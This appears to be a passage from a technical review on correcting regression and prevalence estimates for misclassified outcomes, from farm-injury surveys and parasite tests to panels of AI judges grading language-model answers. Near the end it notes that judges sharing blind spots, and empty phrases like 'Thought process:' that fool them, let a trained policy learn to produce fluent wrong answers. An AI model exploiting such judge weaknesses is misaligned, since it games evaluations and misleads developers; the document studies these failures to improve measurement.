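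Class-conditional errors shrink the estimated effects. Meyer and Mittag show that in a linear model every slope shrinks by the same factor, Youden's J, so the relative sizes of the effects stay the same. The effects of case-dependent errors are less predictable. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a paper on language models as annotators, simulates a drug trial in which the true treatment coefficient is 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62. A second annotator had higher overall accuracy but missed adverse events specifically in the treated group, and its labels gave an estimate of 0.37.

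Errors that cancel out on average can still bias a comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a language model's answers are δ/2 too high for one group and δ/2 too low for another of equal size. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

### The Magder-Hughes algorithm

In 1997, Magder and Hughes published a way to maximise the likelihood above with ordinary regression software, for analysts who are willing to treat sensitivity and specificity as known. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior with all its weight on one pair of values. The algorithm has four steps:

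1. Choose starting coefficients, for instance from a regression on the uncorrected reports, and calculate πᵢ for each person.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate wᵢ, the probability that the person really had an injury given the report. This is πᵢSeᵢ / pᵢ for a reported injury and πᵢ(1 − Seᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ) if the household reported none.
3. Enter each person in the dataset twice, once as injured with weight wᵢ and once as uninjured with weight 1 − wᵢ, and fit a weighted logistic regression.
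4. Recalculate πᵢ from the new coefficients and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coefficients stop changing.

Suppose someone's current πᵢ is 5%, sensitivity is 0.689 and specificity is 0.983. If the household reported an injury, that person counts as 68% injured and 32% uninjured in the next regression. If it did not, the person counts as 1.6% injured. This internal correction is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model.

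### What households reported and what medical records showed

The injury data came from a telephone survey of farm and ranch households in Minnesota, Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota and Wisconsin. Luan and colleagues picked one person at random from each household and removed incomplete records, which left 3,687 people. Households reported that 135 of these people (3.7%) had a farm injury in the first half of 1999. The rate was 0.9% among people who did no farm work and 11.1% among those who worked 1,000 to 1,499 hours in the six months.

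The error rates came from an earlier study in Olmsted County, Minnesota, where researchers could compare telephone answers with medical records for almost every resident:

| | Medical records show an injury | No injury |
|---|---|---|
| Household reported an injury | 42 | 17 |
| Household reported none | 19 | 964 |
| Total | 61 | 981 |

This gives a sensitivity of 68.9% (95% interval 57% to 81%) and a specificity of 98.3% (97.5% to 99.1%).

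Luan and colleagues then checked whether the error rates varied between people. They found no variation in sensitivity, although 61 injured people are too few to rule it out, but specificity did vary. The odds of a false report were about five times higher when the male head of the household answered the phone than when the female head did, and each doubling of a person's working hours raised the odds by about 43%. In the fitted model, an uninjured person who did no farm work had a 0.04% chance of a false report if the female head answered, while an uninjured person who worked 1,000 hours had a 6% chance if the male head answered.

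If both people have a true injury risk of 5%, these differences make a reported injury 99% likely to be real for the first person but only 38% likely for the second. With the average specificity, the Magder-Hughes algorithm would give both reports a weight of 68%. The specificity model is uncertain, however, because it is based on only 17 false reports.

### Three analyses of the same simulated reports

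To compare corrections, Luan and colleagues needed data for which they knew the truth. They drew people from the survey, kept their real age, gender and working hours, and simulated true injuries from a logistic model in which the coefficient for the logarithm of hours was 0.288. They then simulated reports with a sensitivity of 0.689 and a specificity that depended on hours and on who answered the phone. They ran 200 simulations with 1,000 people and 500 with 3,687. The results for the hours coefficient were:

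| Analysis | Bias, n = 1,000 | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% interval | Bias, n = 3,687 | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True injuries, no errors | 0.006 | 0.021 | 91.5% | 0.000 | 0.002 | 92.8% |
| Reports, unadjusted | 0.073 | 0.026 | 94.0% | 0.068 | 0.007 | 72.6% |
| Adjusted, constant specificity | 0.315 | 0.215 | 98.9% | 0.277 | 0.091 | 41.4% |
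| Adjusted, case-dependent specificity | −0.043 | 0.043 | 89.6% | −0.060 | 0.007 | 79.8% |

The adjustment with constant specificity gave an average estimated effect of 0.60 in the smaller samples, about twice the true value of 0.29. Its intervals still covered the true value in 98.9% of those samples, but only because they were very wide. With 3,687 people, the intervals narrowed around an estimate that was less accurate than the unadjusted one, and coverage fell to 41.4%.

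Even the case-dependent correction did not clearly improve the estimates at these sample sizes. With 1,000 people, it reduced the bias but raised the variance from 0.021 to 0.041. Its mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, was higher than that of the unadjusted analysis. Predictions also became less accurate. For a person whose true risk was 15%, the average prediction was 14% without adjustment, 20% with case-dependent specificity and 26% with constant specificity.

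A sample of 1,000 contains only about 37 injured people. When Luan and colleagues simulated 14,748 people, about 540 of them injured, the case-dependent correction finally had the lower error, at 0.0051 compared with 0.0057. They concluded that in this setting a correction improves point estimates only with more than 500 true events. They still recommended a correction for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, where bias matters more. A developer who only needs a model's predictions may therefore be better off not correcting a small set of labels, but one who wants to know whether length affects correctness should probably correct them.

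Some of the simulation results are hard to explain. The bias of a correctly specified model should shrink as the sample grows, but the bias of the case-dependent correction went from −0.043 to −0.060. In a separate set of simulations with 3,687 people, hours had no true effect on injuries. The unadjusted intervals covered zero only 30% of the time, the case-dependent ones 63%, and the constant-specificity ones 97%, even though subtracting a constant rate should have made the spurious effect larger. The simulated errors may not have exactly matched the fitted models, so the precise figures are somewhat uncertain, but simple algebra and a second dataset both support the main finding.

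Finally, Luan and colleagues applied the case-dependent correction to the real survey. The hours coefficient fell from 0.288 to 0.189, with an interval from 0.031 to 0.347. Doubling a person's hours thus raises the odds of injury by about 14%, compared with 22% from the raw reports.

### Why a constant correction inflated the effect

Let f be the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. Solving the reporting equation for the true odds gives

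π / (1 − π) = (p − f) / (Se − p).

Suppose two groups have reported injury rates of 2% and 8%, which give a raw odds ratio of 4.3. With f at 1.7% and sensitivity at 0.689, the corrected odds ratio is 23, because subtracting 1.7 points removes most of the lower rate but only about a fifth of the higher one. Other constant error rates have a smaller or larger effect, but as long as both reported rates lie between f and the sensitivity, the correction can only move the odds ratio further from 1.

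Raising the estimate is correct when errors are class-conditional, because such errors make the effect look smaller than it is. In the farm simulations, the raw effect was already too large. Many of the extra injury reports from people who worked long hours were false, so the estimate needed to fall from 0.36 to 0.29. No adjustment that assumed constant sensitivity and specificity could have lowered it.

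Households in the survey reported eight injuries among the 880 people who did no farm work, but at the average specificity, about 15 false reports would be expected even if nobody in this group had been injured. The Rogan-Gladen formula therefore gives the group a negative injury rate. A logistic model cannot produce a negative probability, so it fits such data by pushing the risk at low hours towards zero and making the curve steeper. In the simulations with 1,000 people, the average estimated intercept was −8.5, compared with a true value of −5.6. Calculating the Rogan-Gladen estimate for each group separately, and not just for the whole sample, is a quick way to detect this problem.

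Meyer and Mittag found the same pattern in data where they knew the real outcomes. They linked survey answers about food stamps, a US welfare benefit, to administrative records for households in Illinois and Maryland. In the American Community Survey, about 26% of recipient households failed to report the benefit and 2.4% of other households wrongly reported it. They estimated how receiving the benefit depends on a household's characteristics, using probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression:

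| Analysis | Coefficient for poverty index | Coefficient for age 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| True receipt, from records | −0.0060 | −0.406 |
| Survey answers, unadjusted | −0.0071 | −0.417 |
| Constant error rates, fixed at their true averages | −0.0094 | −0.529 |
| Constant error rates, estimated from the survey alone | −0.0188 | −0.827 |
| Case-dependent error rates, from linked records | −0.0059 | −0.395 |

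Both constant-rate corrections did worse than no correction, even though one used the true average error rates. The correction worked when its assumption of class-conditional errors held. When Meyer and Mittag simulated such errors at the same average rates, fixing the rates at those averages cut the bias in these two coefficients from over 20% to about 2%.

### What a prior on specificity can and cannot fix

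The Magder-Hughes algorithm does not account for uncertainty about the error rates, which is large here, especially for sensitivity. The obvious improvement is to put Beta priors on the two rates. Updating flat priors with the Olmsted County counts gives Beta(43, 20) for sensitivity and Beta(965, 18) for specificity.

*Binomial Regression with Misclassification* (Paulino, Soares and Neuhaus, 2003) fitted a model of this kind to data on 104 young women, 54 of whom tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV). A medical expert put the false-positive rate at around 5% and the false-negative rate at around 7%, and gave upper limits that set the width of the Beta priors. The fitting procedure resembles the Magder-Hughes algorithm but uses random draws instead of weights. Each cycle draws the number of wrong positive and negative results in each group, adds those counts to the Beta priors to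 draw new error rates, and then draws new regression coefficients based on the imputed true outcomes. After many cycles, the spread of the draws reflects uncertainty about the error rates as well as sampling error.

In simulations, priors on sensitivity and specificity help when they are close to the true values. *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Misclassified Binary Data* (2026), which models the reporting of spousal violence, tested priors that were right on average but usually a little off in any one dataset. These priors substantially reduced the bias in several coefficients.

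A wider prior would not have corrected the farm estimate, however. This follows from the algebra above, not from a simulation. A Beta prior on a single specificity produces a weighted mixture of constant-specificity fits, and widening the prior changes only the weights. In a large sample, every one of those fits gives an hours coefficient at least as large as the unadjusted value of about 0.36, and the true value is 0.29. If the prior is wide enough, the low injury rate among people who did no farm work will pull the false-positive rate towards zero and the estimate back towards the unadjusted one. The interval will be wider than with a fixed specificity and may include the true value in a small sample. With more data, it will shrink around a value that is still too high.

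The prior needs to cover the way specificity varies between people. One option is to write

logit(Spᵢ) = γ₀ + γ₁·log(hoursᵢ + 1)

and put a prior on γ₁ as well as on γ₀. A constant specificity amounts to a prior that fixes γ₁ at exactly zero, much as pooling the antibody laboratories fixed the variation between them at zero. A prior centred on zero but with some width would let the interval extend below 0.36, because a negative γ₁ attributes some of the extra reports at long hours to error. The same reasoning applies to a reward model trained on preferences if the flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one, varies by comparison.

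Without trusted outcomes, it is hard to tell whether a correction has helped. Ford, Rooney and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, added priors on misclassification rates to models of dementia risk based on British general practice records. In synthetic data, the priors brought the coefficients much closer to the truth. In the real records, they increased every coefficient but did not improve classification accuracy. A correction that assumes constant error rates tends to increase coefficients whether or not its assumptions are right, so the increase is not evidence of a better estimate. Ford and colleagues also had trouble finding suitable priors. In the studies they collected, the share of dementia cases that doctors had recorded ranged from 38% to 65%.

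### A trusted subsample within the study

The most direct remedy is to check the true outcome for some of the study's participants. *A Simple Bayesian Analysis of Misclassified Binary Data with a Validation Substudy* (Prescott and Garthwaite, 2002) presents a two-stage method for case-control studies in which researchers know the correct value of an error-prone variable for a random subset of participants. The first stage analyses that subset, and its posterior becomes the prior for the second stage, which analyses the remaining participants.

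In the farm survey, checking a random subsample would have meant looking up medical records for a few hundred of the 3,687 people. Luan and colleagues had to assume that error rates from one Minnesota county in 1986–88, when the interviews covered a full year, also applied to five states and a six-month period in 1999. A random subsample removes the need for that assumption and, if it contains enough errors, can also show whether the error rates vary with hours. *Bayesian model selection for logistic regression with misclassified outcomes* (Gerlach and Stamey, 2007) uses a small trusted sample for this purpose, in a model that treats as uncertain which covariates affect the outcome and which affect the errors.

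A purely random audit is inefficient when positives are rare. Among 500 people drawn at random from the farm survey, only about 18 would have a reported injury. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* allows the chance of an audit to depend on anything recorded for everyone, including the error-prone outcome itself. Researchers could then audit more of the reported injuries and more of the people who worked long hours. But sensitivity calculated directly from the audited counts would be too high, because the sample would contain extra reported injuries. The analysis has to account for how they chose the audited cases.

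Meyer and Mittag's results show how much trusted outcomes can help. Their case-dependent corrections used the linked records to model the errors and came close to the true coefficients in both surveys. Meyer and Mittag also estimated an error model on Illinois households and applied it in Maryland. The errors followed a measurably different pattern there, but the corrected coefficients were still closer to the truth overall than the unadjusted ones.

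A large enough trusted subsample may make the other labels unnecessary. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested regressions on labels written by language models. Without correction, 30–38% of tests for effects that did not exist gave false positives, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. One correction method brought the rate down to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, a regression on those labels alone gave the best trade-off between false positives and effects that were missed or had the wrong sign. Meyer and Mittag likewise note that when researchers have complete trusted data for part of a sample, there is often a good case for using only that part. Correction is most useful when the trusted sample is large enough to show the pattern of errors but too small to answer the main question.

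### Reading error rates from the shape of the curve

A regression also contains some information about the error rates even if nobody has checked any outcomes. With constant error rates and a single covariate x, the probability of a positive report is

p(x) = (1 − Sp) + J·h(β₀ + β₁x),

where h is the S-shaped logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The reported rate therefore levels off at the false-positive rate at one end and at the sensitivity at the other. If the data cover enough of the curve, an analyst can in principle estimate both error rates from its shape.

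*On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact conditions under which this is possible when J is positive. A single covariate must affect the outcome and take at least four different values, because the model has four unknowns (β₀, β₁, Se and Sp) and each value supplies one equation. If the covariate has no effect, every group has the same reported rate, which leaves the same problem as in a simple prevalence survey. Several covariates can be enough even if each takes fewer than four values. For example, three yes-or-no covariates are enough if all three affect the outcome.

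The HPV study shows how weak this kind of identification can be. It had three yes-or-no risk factors, and Duan and colleagues' result implies that the data could determine the error rates only if all three had an effect. The 95% interval for the effect of having a new sexual partner was clearly above zero, but the intervals for the other two included zero. Paulino and colleagues warned that the prior can strongly influence such a posterior, however large the sample.

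Identification also requires that the logistic curve is correct and the error rates are constant. In the farm survey, reported injury rates ran from about 1% to 11%, far below the upper end of the curve, so the data provided little information about sensitivity. The lower end could identify the false-positive rate only if that rate were the same for people with short and long hours, and it was not. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions*, which considers errors in one direction only, adds that the estimated error rate may depend mostly on a few cases that are labelled negative although the model predicts they are almost certainly positive.

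Meyer and Mittag tried this approach on the food stamp surveys and got very different answers. In the American Community Survey, the fitted curve implied that 61% of recipients had failed to report the benefit, when the true figure was about 26%. In the Current Population Survey, it implied that none had, when about 39% actually had. Even when they simulated class-conditional errors in the same data, the method often failed to converge, and in about 1% of runs the coefficients were wrong by several hundred percent. Fixing the error rates at outside estimates made the results much more stable in those simulations.

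Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024) are more optimistic in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*. They estimate error rates that vary with covariates without any trusted outcomes, assuming only that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1. They recommend fairly flat priors because badly specified priors on the error rates tend to give poor results. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for the method. The method still needs correct equations for both the outcome and the errors. In the farm survey, longer hours raised both the risk of injury and the risk of a false report. Without medical records, only the exact shapes of the curves relating hours to each risk could separate the two effects, and there is no good reason to believe that either curve is exactly logistic.

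Repeated labels are a more dependable source of information. Pires and Quinino (2019), in *Repeated responses in misclassification binary regression*, found that correction methods can lead to serious errors of inference when each case has only one reading. In their simulations, several independent readings per case gave estimates that were closer to those from error-free data and varied less. The farm survey might have obtained repeated readings by interviewing a second member of each household, although two relatives may well forget the same injury.

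## Several imperfect raters and no answer key: from parasite tests to panels of AI judges

Some infections have no fully reliable test, and open-ended writing has no answer key. Researchers can still collect several imperfect ratings of each case and compare them. Under certain assumptions, the pattern of agreement is enough to estimate each rater's error rates and the true rate of positive cases. These estimates can be wrong if raters agree because they make the same mistakes.

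### Two tests for a parasitic worm

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) analysed two tests for the parasitic worm *Strongyloides* in 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. One is a stool examination, in which a technician looks for the worm under a microscope, so false positives are rare but many infections are missed. The other is a blood test for antibodies, which can also come from other parasites or a cured infection.

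| | Stool positive | Stool negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood positive | 38 | 87 | 125 |
| Blood negative | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 122 | 162 |

The raw infection rate is 25% according to the stool examination and 77% according to the blood test. To reconcile the two, Joseph and colleagues asked tropical disease experts at McGill University for a plausible range for each test's sensitivity and specificity. They turned each range into a Beta prior with its mean at the centre of the range and a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range's width. The range for stool sensitivity, 5% to 45%, became Beta(4.44, 13.31), which carries about as much information as 18 patients. The prior on prevalence was flat.

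| Quantity | Experts' range | Posterior median, both tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool sensitivity | 5–45% | 31% | 22–44% |
| Stool specificity | 90–100% | 96% | 91–99% |
| Blood sensitivity | 65–95% | 89% | 80–95% |
| Blood specificity | 35–100% | 67% | 36–95% |
| Prevalence | none given | 76% | 52–91% |

With the stool results alone, the estimated prevalence was 74%, with an interval from 41% to 98%. This estimate is three times the raw rate because the experts thought the stool examination finds only about a quarter of infections. The blood results alone gave 80%, with an interval from 23% to 99%. Using both tests narrowed the interval to 39 points, but the researchers learned almost nothing from the data about the specificity of the blood test. If 76% of the refugees were infected, only about 39 people were not, and false positives could occur only among them.

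The interval for prevalence also depends on how confident the experts were. It became 41% to 91% when Joseph and colleagues widened every prior range by ten points, and 58% to 94% when they narrowed the ranges by ten points. Treating uncertain rates as exact had a much larger effect. Fixing the blood test's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70% gives an interval of 78% to 99% from the blood results alone, about a quarter as wide as the interval from the same results with priors.

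### Counting unknowns against frequencies

The priors had so much influence because the table contains too little information. Its four cells add up to a known total, so only three frequencies are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each test. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, list some of the solutions that fit the table perfectly. Prevalence could be 25% with a flawless stool examination, 77% with a flawless blood test, or even 100%.

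More tests or more populations can close the gap:

| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed using the same two tests in two populations. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence, if each test has the same error rates in both populations. The two prevalences must also differ, because otherwise the second population has the same expected frequencies as the first. A developer could use the same design with two judges and two sets of questions, one easy and one hard.

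When the data are informative enough, they can correct a bad prior. UC Davis' *Diagnostic Test Se and Sp Estimation*, a web page of worked examples, applies the Hui-Walter model to two groups of trout tested for a parasite by microscopy and by PCR, a genetic test. The prior for microscopy's sensitivity peaked at 55%. PCR flagged 27 of the 30 fish in the second group, and microscopy detected the parasite in only three of those 27. The posterior median for microscopy's sensitivity was 17%, with an interval from 7% to 32%.

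In 1979, Dawid and Skene applied the same idea to human raters. Their model gives each rater a sensitivity and a specificity and treats the true labels as hidden. They fitted it with the kind of EM algorithm that Magder and Hughes later used. A panel of k raters has 2ᵏ − 1 independent frequencies and 2k + 1 unknowns, so a panel of nine has 511 frequencies for 19 unknowns.

As Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) explain in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the Dawid-Skene model turns the votes on one answer into a weighted sum:

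log-odds(correct) = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ log(Seⱼ / (1 − Spⱼ)) + Σ log((1 − Seⱼ) / Spⱼ)

The first sum runs over the judges who accept the answer and the second over those who reject it. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, an acceptance triples the odds that the answer is correct. If half of all answers are correct, two acceptances from such judges raise the probability to 90%, and five raise it to 99.6%.

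Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only under conditional independence, the assumption that raters err independently once the truth is given. If an answer is wrong, one judge accepting it must not make the other more likely to accept it. The probability that both accept a wrong answer is then (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂). Under this assumption, two judges can agree more often than chance only if both their verdicts depend on the truth. In the model, strong agreement is therefore evidence that both are accurate.

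### When two judges share a blind spot

Suppose two judges each accept 90% of correct answers. A quarter of wrong answers are so fluent that both judges treat them exactly like correct ones and accept 90% of them. The judges each accept 10% of the other wrong answers, independently of one another. Each judge's overall specificity is therefore 0.7. They grade 1,000 answers to easy questions, of which 60% are correct, and 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 20% are correct. The expected votes are:

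| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 570 | 330 |
| Only one accepts | 180 | 180 |
| Both reject | 250 | 490 |

The developer has no answer key and fits the Hui-Walter model with flat priors, assuming only that the judges do better than chance. The model fits these counts perfectly, with the wrong values:

| Quantity | Truth | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of each judge | 0.9 | 0.9 |
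| Specificity of each judge | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| True pass rate, easy questions | 60% | 70% |
| True pass rate, hard questions | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong answers among those both judges accept, hard questions | 51% | 2% |

The 95% intervals for the two pass rates are about 65–75% and 35–45%, so neither contains the true value. More answers would only narrow them around the wrong values. The model has separated the answers that look right to the judges from those that do not, and counted the fluent wrong answers as correct.

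Adding a third judge with the same blind spot would not help, because the model would still fit perfectly. Even if the developer had audited 100 wrong answers for each judge and started from a Beta(71, 31) prior on specificity, enough votes would override the prior and move the estimate to 0.9. In the *Strongyloides* study, by contrast, the prior still affects the estimates however many people take the tests. An identifiable model is therefore not necessarily safer, because the data can override correct outside information when the model's assumptions are false. The developer could at least see that something was wrong from a large gap between the audited and fitted specificities.

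The same thing happened with real tests. UC Davis describes a study of toxoplasmosis in 1,000 sows in which researchers tested the sows' heart muscle for the parasite with a bioassay in mice and cats. A blood test called the modified agglutination test had a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 90.2% when judged against the bioassay. The Hui-Walter estimates, which left out the bioassay and compared the agglutination test only with a second blood test, using two batches of sows as the two populations, were higher, at 100% and 97.3%.

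UC Davis attributes the overestimate to dependence between the two blood tests. Differences between the batches may also have contributed. The agglutination test's specificity, measured against the bioassay, was 87% in the first batch and 94% in the second, but the method assumes it is the same in both.

### Allowing for dependence

Dendukuri and Joseph reanalysed the *Strongyloides* data without assuming independence. Heavily infected people have more worms to find and may also have a stronger antibody response, so both tests may miss the same light infections. The researchers added a covariance term for infected people:

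Pr(both positive | infected) = Se₁·Se₂ + c

The term c is zero under independence and is at most the smaller sensitivity minus Se₁·Se₂. A second term adjusts for correlated false positives among uninfected people. In the example with two judges, both would accept the same wrong answer 9% of the time under independence, but they do so 21% of the time, so the second term is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

The two extra terms bring the number of unknowns to seven, but there are still only three frequencies. Dendukuri and Joseph had no information about the covariances, so they gave both terms flat priors over their possible ranges. They also fitted a second model in which each person has a hidden intensity of infection that affects both tests.

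| Model | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76% | 52–91% |
| Covariance terms | 85% | 54–99% |
| Hidden intensity | 82% | 52–98% |

The independence model had overestimated the tests' accuracy. With the covariance terms, the estimated sensitivity of the blood test fell from 89% to 83%, and more of the people who tested negative twice were probably infected. When the researchers set both covariances to their largest possible values, the median prevalence rose to 91% in the covariance model and 95% in the other model. The conclusion that at least half of the refugees were infected holds up well, but the upper limit of 91% depended on the assumption of independence.

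Dendukuri and Joseph also tried different priors because experts disagreed about the blood test's specificity. With a pessimistic range of 35% to 70%, the covariance model gave a prevalence between 53% and 99%, while an optimistic range of 70% to 100% gave 76% to 99%. Methods without priors need at least four tests to allow for dependence between them.

Researchers at UC Davis also fitted a dependence model with priors to the two blood tests in sows. It gave the agglutination test a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 90%, close to the bioassay figures. Most of that accuracy came from outside information, because the priors for those two rates peaked at 83% and 90%, almost exactly the bioassay values. Allowing for dependence did remove the false confidence. The other blood test had no such prior, and the interval for its sensitivity ran from 49% to 93%.

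### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Developers often combine the verdicts of several AI judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the truth for each pair.

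Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated and converted the average correlation φ into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

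The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. A Dawid-Skene model that treats the nine votes as independent evidence would give these unanimous answers a probability close to 1.

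Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, since many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and a narrow human majority is a debatable standard of truth. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons with fixed correct answers, it had 1.99. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, although a developer without an answer key would not know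 which judge was best.

### Whether better aggregation helps

Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges, not how developers combine their votes. The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7% on the main test, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and the simulation of independent judges. A method that weighted judges by their error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on another dataset.

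Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *CARE*. They assume that each judge's score reflects both the quality of the answer and confounders, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. Their method separates the correlations between judges into a few shared factors and some direct links between particular judges, then treats the strongest shared factor as quality and discounts the rest.

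The researchers tested CARE on 12 benchmarks, using 11 to 20 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. On the six benchmarks with numerical scores, CARE had a lower error than every other method tested, and up to 26.8% lower than majority voting. On the six with yes-or-no or preference labels, one version of CARE beat all the older methods on five. The other version did worse than majority voting on three, and a developer without trusted labels would have trouble choosing between them. The Dawid-Skene model's results ranged from 15 points below majority voting to 10 points above it.

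Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, because no weighting can get three independent votes from a panel that has only about two. But Kohli did not run CARE, and the argument isn't conclusive. The formula for effective votes describes a simple average of the judges, and a method that uses the pattern of agreement can sometimes do better. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so a single vote is uninformative. But the judges tend to vote as a bloc on correct answers and not on wrong ones. With enough judges, a method that detects blocs makes almost no mistakes, while one that treats the judges as independent gets no information from their votes.

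They also tested models of this kind on real votes from six judges, three of which were in Kohli's panel. Their most flexible model lets the correlation between each pair of judges depend on whether the true label is positive or negative. It has 43 unknowns, which are estimated from the 63 frequencies that six judges' votes provide.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Model with dependence |
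|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains suggest that modelling dependence can help even with large judges, so Kohli's measurements are more convincing than the claim that better aggregation cannot work. The studies used different tasks and mostly different judges. Running CARE on the votes of Kohli's panel would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

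No method of aggregation can fix the blind spot in the earlier example, however. If every judge treats fluent wrong answers like correct ones, the votes contain no information that separates the two. The strongest shared factor would be "looks right", and CARE would mislabel it as quality. Zhao and colleagues tested a related problem, empty answers that fool judges, such as a bare "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Majority voting accepted between 44% and 67% of these, depending on the phrase. CARE reduced the rate to zero for two of the six phrases but still accepted 37% to 50% for the other four. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the strongest factor may not be quality.

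### Ranking models without an answer key

Developers who only want to know which model is better can make weaker assumptions. If a judge has the same error rates for every model and does better than chance, its raw pass rate rises with the true pass rate, so the ranking is correct even if nobody knows the error rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct when judges use three or more grades, such as wrong, partly right and right, because different error rates can explain the same scores and imply opposite rankings.

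Their Bayesian method is a close counterpart of the *Strongyloides* analysis. One prior describes how well the judges distinguish between grades, and another how much their error rates vary from model to model. Vossler and colleagues had two small judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, grade 19 models on three benchmarks, and then checked how often the 95% intervals contained each model's true rank:

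| Benchmark | With priors on judge quality | Bootstrap, sampling error only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 74% | 37% |

The intervals with priors were much wider, as they should be when nobody has measured the judges' error rates. Their coverage still fell well short of 95% on Omni-MATH, where many models had similar scores. Allowing error rates to vary more between models hardly changed the ranking on GPQA, but on MMLU Pro the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77. The basic model assumes that judges err independently given the true grade, and relies on the terms for variation between models to account for any remaining correlation.

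Both Kohli and Zhao et al. tested their panels on fixed sets of answers rather than during training. Almost all the measurements of checker errors that Gupta and Joshi collected also used fixed sets. In reinforcement learning, rewarding fluent wrong answers would teach the policy to write more of them. The share of wrong answers in the panel's blind spot could then rise well above the quarter assumed in the example, while the judges continued to agree.

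## Scoring language models with an AI judge of known error rates

A developer who can pay people to label a few hundred answers can measure a judge's error rates instead of inferring them from how often several judges agree. Lee and colleagues use such measurements in their method for reporting judge scores, which is based on the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### From calibration labels to an interval

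The judge alone grades a large test set, which gives the raw pass rate. People and the judge both grade a smaller calibration set, which gives the judge's error rates.

The interval around the corrected pass rate uses the variance formula given earlier for the Rogan-Gladen estimator, except that Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count. This has the same effect on the estimated error rates as a flat prior. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time, at every true pass rate. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, coverage for six models' win rates was between 95% and 99%, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

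The developer can shorten the interval by choosing how many correct and wrong answers to include in the calibration set. For m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of about

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) · √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)),

with a pilot of perhaps ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates. This approximation assumes that both rates are close to 1. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the ratio without that assumption:

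m₀ / m₁ = (1 − π)√(Sp(1 − Sp)) / (π√(Se(1 − Se))).

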